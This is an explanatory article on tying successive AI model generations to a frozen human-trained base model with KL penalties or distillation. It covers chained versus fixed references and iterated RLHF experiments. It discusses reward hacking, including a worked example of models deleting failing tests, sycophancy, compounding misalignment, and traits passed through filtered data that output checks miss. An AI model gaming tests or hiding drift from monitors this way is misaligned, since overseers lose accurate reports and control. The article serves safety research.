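# Regularizing toward an original human-trained base model across AI generations

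## What does it mean to tie each new model to an original human-trained one?

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Given the opening of a letter, it continues the letter plausibly. It has no particular disposition to be useful, and may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is all the training that follows. They fine-tune it on examples of good replies, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and the training procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely.

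AI companies now use finished assistants to help make the next ones. The assistants write training code, produce and filter training text, and grade the replies of models still in training. Each model in the resulting line of descent is one generation. A slight shift in one generation's behaviour can pass into the data, grades or code that developers use to build the next.

Regularizing toward an original base model is a proposed remedy for this. Developers would keep one base model, trained mostly on text that people wrote, and freeze it. During the training of every later generation they would charge the new model for departing from the frozen one. (Regularization is the general term in machine learning for anything added to a training objective to stop a model from fitting its training signal too closely.)

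### Measuring how far a model has moved

Charging for departure requires a number for it. For any prompt, a language model defines a probability for every possible reply, so a comparison of two models is a comparison of two probability distributions. The frozen model in the comparison is the reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln[ P(y) / Q(y) ]

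We take the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply y is under P than under Q, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the probability P gives that reply. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the logarithms are natural, the result is in nats.

KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions can change the result. Suppose a model can give only two replies to a weak poem, one frank and one flattering. The reference model gives the frank reply 99% of the time, and the new model gives each reply half the time. The KL divergence of the new model from the reference model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.61 nats. The divergence of the reference model from the new model is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), or 0.64 nats. The table adds three other cases.

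| Change in the new model | Reference (frank / flattering) | New model (frank / flattering) | KL(new ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes up a rare reply | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Takes up a reply the reference never gives | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% | infinite | 0.69 |
| Almost drops a common reply | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Drops a common reply altogether | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

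The reverse KL, KL(new ‖ reference), penalizes a new model heavily for producing outputs that the reference model rarely produces, but only lightly for dropping outputs that the reference model does produce. The forward KL, KL(reference ‖ new), does the opposite. Lambert writes in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reverse KL to a reference model is the most popular form of regularization in the field as of 2026.

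Developers estimate the reverse KL by sampling, because there are too many possible replies to sum over. The model in training generates a reply, and software adds up the differences between the log probabilities that the two models assign to each token (a word or piece of a word) in that reply. The estimate is the average of these totals over many replies. The penalty therefore measures differences between the models only on the kinds of prompts that developers train on, and the model could in principle change on other prompts without increasing the penalty.

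Some evidence suggests that KL divergence measured on one set of prompts can also indicate how much a model has changed on others. Lambert reports a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who fine-tuned models on new tasks and then checked how much skill the models had lost on old ones. The loss closely tracked the KL divergence between the initial and fine-tuned models (R² = 0.96), even though the researchers measured the divergence only on the new task's prompts. However, the study measured the loss of skills, and a model's values may not fade at the same rate.

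### The penalised objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply drawn from π, and r(x, y) is the reward. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer. The KL coefficient β weights the penalty relative to the reward, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

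This problem has an exact solution, and the solution explains most of what a tie to a reference model can do. Fix one prompt. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[ ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into a single logarithm, that of π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The divisor is nearly a probability distribution over replies, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence from π to this normalised distribution, minus ln Z(x). The second part does not depend on π at all, and the first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best possible model is therefore

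π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal model takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them toward replies with higher reward. If two replies earn equal reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, which is the main reason the choice of reference matters. A reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however large its reward.

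A KL penalty discourages a bad behaviour more strongly the less likely it is under the reference model, but a large enough reward can overcome the penalty whenever that likelihood is above zero. In the weak poem example, suppose a faulty reward model scores the flattering reply one point above the frank one. The reference odds of flattery are 1 to 99, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 1, flattery rises from 1% to 2.7% of replies. At β of about 0.22, the two replies are roughly equally likely, and at β = 0.1 the model flatters 99.5% of the time. The same reference model and faulty reward can therefore produce a mostly frank model or a sycophantic one, depending only on β.

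Natasha Jaques and colleagues used the penalty in 2017 to keep reinforcement learning from undoing what a model had already learned from data. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to pretrained language models in 2019, in early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method later used to produce the first widely used chatbots. The penalty was meant to limit over-optimisation, in which training raises a proxy reward so far that the outcome it was supposed to measure gets worse. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and a model that strays far enough from such text will produce nonsense that scores well. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and easy-to-follow mathematical reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer.

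The penalty was designed to keep a model from over-optimizing its reward during a single training run. According to Lambert, the reference in such a run is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow instructions from examples, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning process. It is seldom the base model. Standard practice therefore measures how far a model has moved since an earlier stage of its training rather than its distance from human text.

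### Why succession raises the question

That distinction hardly matters for a single model, since the base model is only a stage or two back. It matters more when models help to build models. *When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, describes three possible futures for AI development. In the third, AI systems become able to design and train their own successors. It warns that the rare misalignment found in present models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It does not estimate how likely this is. It also allows that capable, well-aligned models might instead find solutions that people have missed, or have the wisdom to stop. The Institute's more specific worry is that nobody may have the tools to tell which outcome they are heading toward.

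One measure of how close this is to present practice is an index Anthropic published in September 2026 of how much of its own research and development AI carries out. Claude led about 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. People were involved in all of the measured work. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models both investigated how each kind of task was done and rated how automated it was. This is a weak way to determine the exact percentage, but the rise over six months is too large to be explained by the raters alone, unless their standards changed a great deal.

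"Supervising AIs improving AIs" (2023), an earlier research agenda, describes how the compounding might work. In it, Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, separates improvements to training algorithms from improvements to training data, and tentatively judges the second kind riskier because a model's behaviour derives mostly from its data. In one example, developers use a model trained on human text to clean up that same text for its successor. The model has a slight bias against some group of people. When it removes passages it rates as factually implausible, it removes somewhat more of the favourable passages about that group than of the hostile ones. The successor, trained on the altered text, is more biased and cleans the text for the model after that, and nothing in the loop corrects the bias. Pope expects the same to happen with any mildly held belief or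 preference, and with style. For example, a model that rewrites text for "quality" may settle on the few styles it rates highly.

Pope's agenda lists "loss of human grounding" as a cause of semantic drift, in which a model's words gradually stop meaning what people mean by them. As models learn more and more from their own output, they lose touch with the human writing that first gave their words a meaning. For value drift, a separate problem, Pope lists anchoring concepts to stable reference points outside the system as a possible remedy. Pope also suggests studying elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. This is similar to a KL tie, but it restrains a network's weights rather than its outputs.

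Pope concentrated on data partly because language models at the time could curate data but were far from doing AI research. That reason has since weakened. A tie on outputs helps here because it applies wherever the shift came from. Whether a bias entered through filtered text or a badly designed reward, it shows up, if at all, as changed probabilities of replies.

### The proposal in two forms

The first form is a penalty. Developers train generation n to maximise

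E[ r_n(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_n ‖ π_0 )

The rewards may change from one generation to the next, but π_0 is always the same original base model. Mathematically, this is ordinary RLHF with a different reference model.

The second form is a distillation target. Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities or sampled outputs. Here the original base model is the permanent teacher, and developers add the matching task to the new generation's other training. Lambert shows that when a model trains on samples from some distribution with the ordinary text-prediction loss, that loss equals the forward KL from the distribution to the model plus a constant. Distillation from samples of the base model therefore reduces KL(π_0 ‖ π_n), which has the two models in the opposite order from the penalty. Some developers already do something similar using documents instead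 of a teacher. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI mixed further training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning because the model had been getting worse on standard language benchmarks.

The order of the two models in the KL divergence determines which kinds of drift the tie resists. The reverse KL penalty would be large for a successor that acquires a habit no human writer has, and also for one with a correct idea that no human writer has had. But it would be small for a successor that keeps a tenth of the human range and drops the rest. If that tenth keeps its internal proportions, the reverse KL is ln 10, about 2.3 nats for a whole reply, so the penalty could do little to discourage the narrowing of style that Pope describes. Distillation would resist that narrowing strongly, and for the same reason it would resist the removal of insults and falsehoods,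 which are common in human text and which developers spend much of post-training trying to suppress. It would also do less to keep out new habits, so a developer worried about both narrowing and new habits would have to combine the two methods. Both methods also need a way to compare an old model with a newer one that may divide text into tokens differently, a practical obstacle that ordinary RLHF does not face.

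Either form can use a fixed anchor or a chained reference. A fixed anchor is one original model that developers use unchanged for every generation. A chained reference is replaced each time, so generation five is tied to generation four, and generation four to generation three. The habit of taking the reference from the latest stage of training produces a chain if developers continue it across generations. Each model can then look close to its predecessor while the small changes permitted at each step add up over generations.

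A fixed anchor measures a model's total departure from the original base model, which is also its main difficulty. A model several generations on ought to differ greatly from that base model, because it knows more, reasons better and behaves as an assistant. KL divergence does not separate these differences from unwelcome ones. A β high enough to stop the drift may therefore block the improvements too, while lowering it to allow them may let in some of the drift. Whether the proposal is workable depends largely on how far the improvements can be separated from the drift.

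The proposal is to use a KL penalty or distillation target to tie a line of models, each helping to build the next, to one human-trained base. Very little published work addresses this whole proposal. Pope describes the problem and hints at the remedy in an agenda, but does not specify a tie of this kind. Most of the evidence has to come from work on parts of the proposal: the theory of penalised optimisation, experiments on single language models, and game-playing and driving agents that researchers have anchored to human behaviour.

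In the closest recent work, *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "anchor" more broadly, for any point at which reference information or human-authorised standards enter an autonomous system from outside. They prove that if two runs of a system can leave identical internal records although the goal has drifted in only one, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Their example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so checking that it exists requires a search of the literature. For training, they conclude that designers must decide which original or authenticated data to retain as synthetic data accumulates.

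The same argument applies to a line of models. If developers check each generation only against its parent, and the parent has already drifted, the comparison may not reveal the drift. A frozen base model adds information from before the line began, but that information is about how people write, including how they lie and flatter. Li and colleagues ask for a standard that some person or institution has authorised, and a base model trained on whatever people happened to publish does not meet that requirement.

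## How does the reference drift when each generation is tied to the last?

When developers tie each generation to its predecessor, the formula for the optimal penalised model shows how quickly the small permitted changes add up.

### How the steps add up

Suppose generation 1 takes the original model π_0 as its reference and trains until it reaches the optimum. Leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and writing ∝ for "proportional to", the result is

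π_1(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Generation 2 trains on the same reward but takes π_1 as its reference:

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp( r/β ) ∝ π_0 · exp( 2r/β )

Every further generation multiplies by exp(r/β) once more, so after n generations

π_n ∝ π_0 · exp( n·r/β ) = π_0 · exp( r / (β/n) )

After n generations, each tied to the last with a coefficient of β, the model is exactly the one that a single generation tied to the original with a coefficient of β/n would reach. Ten generations at β = 0.5 end where one generation at β = 0.05 would, and the tie to the original weakens with each added generation. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for reference resets, in which developers replace the reference with the current model partway through a training run. The same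 algebra applies to a series of separate models.

A fixed anchor does not accumulate in this way. Every generation has π_0 as its reference, so generation n ends at

π_n ∝ π_0 · exp( r_n/β )

where r_n is that generation's own reward. Generation 50 lands in the same place as generation 1 if both train on the same reward. In a chain, by contrast, the rewards of all the generations add up in the exponent, as (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)/β. A mistake in the third generation's reward leaves no trace in the fourth under a fixed anchor, provided developers have corrected it by then. In a chain it persists until some later reward happens to push the other way. Unrelated mistakes partly cancel in the sum, but a mistake that every reward shares, such as a preference for confident wording, grows in proportion to n.

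If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, a fixed anchor keeps the odds of one reply against another within a factor of exp(R/β) of their original value, however many generations follow. When each generation is tied to the last, that limit grows to exp(nR/β) after n generations.

Developers could in principle slow the drift by raising β with each generation. A generation trained with a given β adds 1/β to the total push, so doubling β each time would keep the total below twice the first generation's contribution. But each model could then respond only half as much to its reward as the one before, and within a few generations training would hardly change anything.

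All of this assumes that each generation trains to its optimum. Ackermann and colleagues tested the formula on real training by teaching small language models to summarise Reddit posts. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, while another used β = 0.06 and never reset it. After five resets, the two runs had roughly similar scores on the reward model, as the formula predicts. However, the run with resets scored much higher on a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this difference to the path training takes rather than its end point. The formula therefore seems to predict fairly well how far a chain optimises its proxy reward, but not how good the resulting model is.

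### A rare behaviour over five generations

Suppose the original model, when asked to repair a program, deletes the failing test instead of fixing the code 1 time in 10,000. A flawed grader scores such replies one point higher than all others, and β is 0.5. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The table compares a line of models tied to the original with a line in which each model is tied to its predecessor.

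| Generation | Fixed anchor: frequency of behaviour | Chain: frequency of behaviour | Chain: KL from predecessor (nats) | Chain: KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.54% | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.07% | 3.9% | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.07% | 23% | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.07% | 69% | 0.47 | 5.7 |

When each generation is tied to the last, the behaviour reaches about 69% by the fifth generation, which is the rate a single generation tied to the original would reach at β = 0.1. With the fixed anchor, it stays near 0.07% as long as the reward stays the same.

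The KL divergence between successive models gives little warning of the drift. A developer who allowed each model up to 0.5 nats from its predecessor would approve all five. The five steps sum to about 0.76 nats, yet the fifth model is about 5.7 nats from the original. Over the first two generations, the behaviour becomes more than fifty times as common, but neither step exceeds 0.01 nats. Steps that small would be hard to notice among the ordinary changes of training. Later steps can shrink because a bad behaviour is already so common that it has little room to grow. A sixth generation would delete tests 94% of the time, but its distance from the fifth would fall to 0.20 nats.

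### Why small steps do not guarantee a small total

The gap between 0.76 and 5.7 nats comes from a general property of KL divergence. For example, the output might be a single number, such as a measure of how flattering a reply is, that follows a normal distribution with variance 1. A reward that rises linearly with flattery shifts the average by the same amount δ in every generation and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the square of the difference between their averages. Each generation's divergence from the last is therefore δ²/2, but n steps in the same direction move the average by nδ, so the divergence from the original is n²δ²/2.

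With δ = 0.2, each step measures 0.02 nats. If every generation moves in the same direction, the steps sum to 0.2 nats after ten generations, but the distance from the original is 2 nats. After fifty, the sum is 1 nat and the distance is 50. If each generation instead moves in a random direction, the squares of the movements add up on average, so the expected distance grows only in proportion to n and matches the sum of the steps. A small persistent bias therefore moves a chain much further from the original than random error of the same size.

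KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the ordinary distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this with three policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A trusted policy never takes one particular action. A base policy trained to imitate it gives that action a tiny probability, and a new policy copies the base policy exactly. The divergence of the trusted policy from the base policy is tiny, and the divergence of the new policy from the base policy is zero, but the divergence of the new policy from the trusted policy is infinite.

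This matters for both kinds of tie. In a chain with the usual reverse KL penalty, a reply that the original model never gives keeps zero probability in every generation, so the total divergence does not become infinite as it does in the proof. But if the original model gives a reply a low enough probability, the total can still exceed the sum of the divergences at each step by any factor. With a fixed anchor, the proof applies to the link between people and the base model, so a small KL divergence from the base model does not guarantee that a model stays close to the people whose writing the base model imitates.

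A KL budget for each generation therefore doesn't set a limit on drift across the whole line. Developers who prefer a chained reference could still keep the original model and measure every generation's distance from it, or penalize distance from both the original and the previous generation.

### Moving references in current practice

Some developers already move the reference deliberately within a single training run. In the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. The initial reference was therefore the kind of model that the proposal would freeze. Training ran for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model.

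This divides the run into 26 stretches. If each stretch had reached its optimum, the final model would match one tied to the base model with a coefficient of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. That figure is only a rough guide, because 400 steps are probably too few to reach the optimum and DeepSeek's algorithm also rescales rewards within each group of replies. The starting coefficient of 0.001 was already low, and replacing the reference model loosened the tie to the base model further.

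DeepSeek said it replaced the reference because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and the company wanted to balance room for exploration against stable training. The choice makes sense for that purpose, but it is nearly the opposite of the proposal's purpose, which is to keep later models close to the original reference.

The type of reward made the accumulated drift less risky than it might have been. DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's replies with rules, such as comparing a final answer to a known solution or running code against test cases. It avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit them during long training. Even so, R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which the rewards did not measure. DeepSeek linked the mixing to the many languages in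 the base model's training data. It did not report a comparison run with a fixed reference, so how much replacing the reference contributed is unknown.

When training the later DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek again replaced the reference model every 400 steps in the first stage of reinforcement learning, and added a reward for using one language consistently. It used rewards based on learned preferences only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Limiting the number of steps on a less reliable reward is another way to limit how far training moves the model in total, and it does not require an anchor.

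### Restarting from the original or continuing from the latest

The closest tests of chaining under an imperfect reward come from iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect preferences, train a reward model and optimise the language model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such iterations on Pythia 410M, a small open language model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled the preferences used to train much smaller reward models and provided a stable "true" score for checking the results.

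The experiment compared three ways to begin each iteration. One group of models restarted from the original fine-tuned model, another continued from the model the previous iteration produced, and a third began from a weighted average of the previous iteration's starting and final weights.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable method. Models that continued from the latest version began each new iteration already far from the original, because the KL divergence had compounded. They over-optimised early and did not recover, and in the third and fourth iterations their average true score never rose above zero. Models that restarted from the original, with preference data combined in the same way, improved in every iteration. Models with averaged weights improved steadily on average, especially with a larger reward model, but still performed worse than those that restarted,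 and the individual runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

The best results came from restarting the language model while training each new reward model on the preferences from all iterations so far. The original model stayed the same and the reward improved. Gains still shrank after three iterations, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also note that repeated restarts limit how much a model can gain from continued optimisation.

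These results are better evidence for a fixed starting point than for a fixed penalty. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, and some models moved more than 200 nats from the original, so the penalty constrained them only weakly. The original was also a model already trained to follow instructions, not a base model. Four iterations with one small language model and simulated judges cannot show what would happen over many generations of large models.

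Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, mystical effusiveness and hostility to humanity, then followed those traits as each new model was trained on material from the previous one. Some experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. DPO also has a reference model and a coefficient β. The previous model wrote the preferred replies and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. This setup represents users who consistently prefer whatever the newest model does.

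When each cycle began from the latest model and also used it as the reference, traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings, sometimes until they reached an extreme. Replies usually stayed fairly coherent, although sentences became very short in some runs. When each cycle instead began from the initial model and used that as the reference, traits grew in only one configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

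The formula predicts this pattern, but the experiment cannot show how much of it is due to the reference. In both the DPO runs and Wolf and colleagues' weight averaging, the reference was always the model from which the cycle started. Developers could instead continue training from the latest model while still penalising distance from the original, but neither study tested this combination. In theory the starting weights do not affect the optimum, but in practice training stops before reaching it.

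### Chains of imitation

A chain can also form without any reward, if developers train each generation to reproduce the outputs of the previous one. The models still drift, because each copy is imperfect and its errors reflect the learner's biases.

Researchers who study the evolution of human language call this process iterated learning. One person learns a language from examples and produces new examples, which the next person learns from. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability of each possible language before any examples, and combines it with the examples to form a posterior, the updated probabilities. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if each learner picks a language at random according to the posterior and then speaks it to the next, the chain converges to the prior. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) recount this result in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*.

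Suppose a teacher's language is already a random draw from the prior. Each combination of language and examples then has the probability that the learner's model assigns to it, so a language drawn from the learner's posterior is also a random draw from the prior. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) likens the process to Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that draws each unknown in turn, given the others. As long as the chain can get from any language to any other, the starting language eventually stops affecting the result.

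A verb's past tense could be regular, like "wringed", or irregular, like "wrung". Suppose every learner starts out 90% confident that verbs are regular. The first speaker uses the irregular form, and the examples each speaker passes to the next show the wrong form only 1% of the time. The chance that the irregular form is in use is 91% after one generation, 40% after ten and 10% after fifty, which is the learners' prior probability for that form. More reliable examples would slow the change, but the chance would still end at 10%.

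If language models behaved like this, a long chain of distillation would eventually lose what the original human text contributed and keep what is easy for the networks to learn. But language models match the theory only loosely. Ordinary training is not exact Bayesian inference, and a model may choose the most probable answer instead of sampling from its posterior, in which case the proof no longer applies. Still, experiments show learners' biases growing along a chain. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small neural networks each. The networks had a slight preference for "monotone" words, such as "most" or "few", whose truth follows a simple pattern as a set grows or shrinks. Their languages started with random meanings and became almost entirely monotone.

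Guo and colleagues tested similar predictions on the open language models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages and the researchers trained the next model on them. By the end, irregular English verb forms had fallen by 43% in LLaMA's text. Diversity among the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had dropped to 32% of its original level, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

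Guo and colleagues also started some chains from ordinary text and others from an artificial, highly regular corpus. One measure, how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the chains started from ordinary text and from 0.52 to 0.33 in those started from the artificial corpus. The theory would predict this narrowing gap if the starting text were losing its influence, though ten generations are too few to be sure that the chains had stopped changing. They describe the link to Bayesian learning as a structural resemblance, not a mathematical equivalence.

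Imitation may be less dangerous for particular bad traits than for variety. Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly persisted or faded when each model learned from its predecessor's replies or documents. A trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs with generated documents. When the researchers reran the reply chains in which a trait had grown, retraining the first model too, the growth recurred in just 1 of 170 attempts. Where traits did grow, the models often became incoherent, and one replied almost entirely in emojis. Imitation weakens a trait with each copy, unlike a repeated reward, which strengthens it.

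The speed of drift in these experiments can depend on technical details that have little to do with learning. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight small models on their own text and found that the rapid loss of variety came from the software used to generate the text. It reused the same sequence of random numbers for every passage in every generation, so phrases chosen once by chance kept being chosen. For one model, the share of distinct four-word phrases fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. Giving each request its own random numbers removed the rapid loss. Five of the eight models then drifted slowly, and three became incoherent even though their variety scores stayed high. Reports of very fast collapse are therefore weak evidence about how quickly a well-run line of models would change.

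### What a fixed anchor leaves open

A fixed reference doesn't drift, but a model's behaviour can still drift through its training data. Guo and colleagues started every generation from a fresh copy of the same base model. Only text passed from one generation to the next, and that was enough to change the language the models produced.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, show that even filtered data can pass a trait from one model to the next. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to prefer owls, and had it write number sequences. After removing every output that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, and repeated this for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every test reply. That share fell to 56% of replies in the next generation and to 21% in the tenth. The unmodified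 original model mentioned owls in none of 300 replies.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, a standing instruction used throughout training, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. Activity inside the networks was still shifted in the direction of the original owl-preferring models, so checking only the replies in that setting would have missed the trait. The experiment was limited to one harmless trait and trained only a small set of added parameters, and the researchers chose two of the three starting models because many of their outputs passed the filter. Neither Vo and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues used a KL penalty, so these experiments show that a fixed starting point is insufficient but don't test whether a fixed penalty would be enough.

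Keeping the original human text in the training data might help more directly. In a simple statistical model of word sequences, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) finds that the share of text replaced in each round affects how fast the text drifts but not where it ends up. Replacing a smaller share only delays the outcome, since the original text still eventually disappears. Liu and Han report a more favourable theoretical result, that accumulated errors stay bounded when the real data is kept in every generation's training set.

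Drift can also pass from one generation to the next through the reward. A fixed anchor removes the effect of past rewards only if the current reward is independent of past models, and companies already use models as graders. Suppose that a behaviour's log odds are L above their original value in one generation, and a grader built from that generation gives the behaviour an extra reward of c·L. With a fixed anchor, the next model's log odds are (c/β)·L above the original value, so the drift shrinks if c is below β and grows if c is above it, until the reward reaches its maximum. In a chain, the next model's drift is (1 + c/β)·L, which grows whenever c is positive. With β = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the drift halves in each generation under a fixed anchor and grows by half in a chain. If c is 1 instead, the drift doubles in each generation even under a fixed anchor.

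People's choices can create a similar loop. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models successive AI systems trained on outputs that their owner and users select. Depending on how the owner's and users' preferences relate, the systems may collapse onto what both sides like, settle on a bland compromise or follow the owner's preferences. A KL penalty would limit how far these selections could shift each model, but it would not correct the selections themselves.

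A penalty in one stage of training does not constrain the other stages. Other models influenced DeepSeek-R1 at several points in its training. R1-Zero wrote reasoning examples, another DeepSeek model rewrote them for readability, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned on such examples before the first stage of reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned again before the second. A DeepSeek model also judged the pairs of replies used to train the reward model for helpfulness. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning would not measure a change already introduced by fine-tuning unless its reference came from before that stage.

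Applying the penalty at every stage would close some of these gaps, but Roe and colleagues warn that a penalty of this kind may not prevent slow drift in higher-level behaviour. The penalty adds up differences in the probabilities of individual tokens, so it might miss a gradual change in a model's general outlook. For example, a model could become slightly more deferential in thousands of ways, each of which barely changes the probability of any particular sentence.

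## How can an old model constrain a new one of different size and design?

A KL penalty works only if the frozen reference model can assign a probability to whatever the new model writes. Within one training run it can, because the reference is an earlier copy of the same network. An original base model would have to do the same for models built years later, with different vocabularies, longer inputs and abilities it never had.

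### What the scoring takes

Lambert's code computes the penalty by running each finished reply through both networks once, which yields a probability for every possible token at every position. The two networks can differ in size and internal design as long as they use the same tokens, so a model with a billion parameters can score the output of one with a trillion.

Using a frozen original model as an anchor adds a moderate amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, running a token through a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so generating a reply and training on it takes about eight per parameter for each token. A frozen model of the same size adds two, or 25%, and one a tenth of the size adds 2.5%. If new models keep growing, the original will add a smaller percentage, though it will still take up memory.

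Comparing the models' full distributions at each position gives more information than looking up one token, but it takes more computation. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes comparing only the k tokens that the new model rates most likely, or only the token it actually produced. For a reply of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the full comparison needs 1.5 billion probabilities from each model. The top-k comparison needs 500,000 when k = 50, and the single-token comparison needs 10,000. The single-token comparison is the noisiest. The top-k comparison leaves out any token that is likely under the old model but no longer likely under the new one, so it provides little information about narrowing.

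### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers often change the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. An old tokenizer might cut "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and a new one into "unhelp" and "ful". The old model has no probability for "unhelp" because that token is not in its vocabulary.

The software can still re-split the reply with the old tokenizer and compute the old model's probability for the whole reply. The result is too low, though usually only slightly, because the old model also gives some probability to other ways of splitting the same text. The bigger problem is that training gets only one number for a reply of perhaps thousands of tokens, and that number doesn't show where the new model departed from the old one.

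A longer context causes a different problem. Suppose the old model accepts at most 2,000 tokens and the new one writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The old model could score each token using only the 2,000 before it, but it would then have little basis for predicting a name that last appeared 20,000 tokens earlier. The penalty would therefore count against the new model even when it used the name correctly.

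Images are a harder problem because a text-only model cannot take them as input. If a user uploads a photograph and asks what it shows, the old model can only estimate how likely the answer is without seeing the photograph. An accurate description of an unusual scene would therefore receive a larger penalty than a vague one. Developers could give the old model a written caption, but another model would probably have to write it.

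When the new model uses tools, the transcript includes text it did not generate, such as search results, and the software should leave this text out of the sum. The model's commands to the tools are harder to handle because they often use special markers and rigid formats that were rare or absent in the old model's training text. If the old model gives a marker a probability of one in a million, each use adds about 14 nats to the sum. Developers could exempt commands from the penalty, but an AI agent uses commands to delete files or send messages, so a restraint would matter most there.

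In each of these cases, the old model gives a tiny probability to a reasonable token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that the gradient of the reverse KL, which determines how far a training step moves the model, has no fixed upper limit, even when the old model gives every token some probability. A few unfamiliar tokens could therefore outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The proof does not imply that such training is always unstable, and developers could cap each token's contribution. But a cap would also weaken the penalty on new bad habits, because the old model gives a very low probability to those tokens too.

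### Matching models with different tokenizers

Most work on this problem comes from distillation, where developers want a small model to learn from a large one that uses a different set of tokens. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (2024) introduced universal logit distillation, which sorts each model's next-token probabilities from highest to lowest and penalises differences between the two lists. The small model also trains on the correct next token as usual.

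Sorting removes the need for a shared vocabulary, but it discards which token each probability belongs to. Suppose the old model gives "honest" 70% and "kind" 30%, while the new one gives "flattering" 70% and "vague" 30%. The sorted lists are identical, so the penalty is zero. Matching sorted lists might help a student learn how confident to be, but it would be a poor way to preserve what the old model says.

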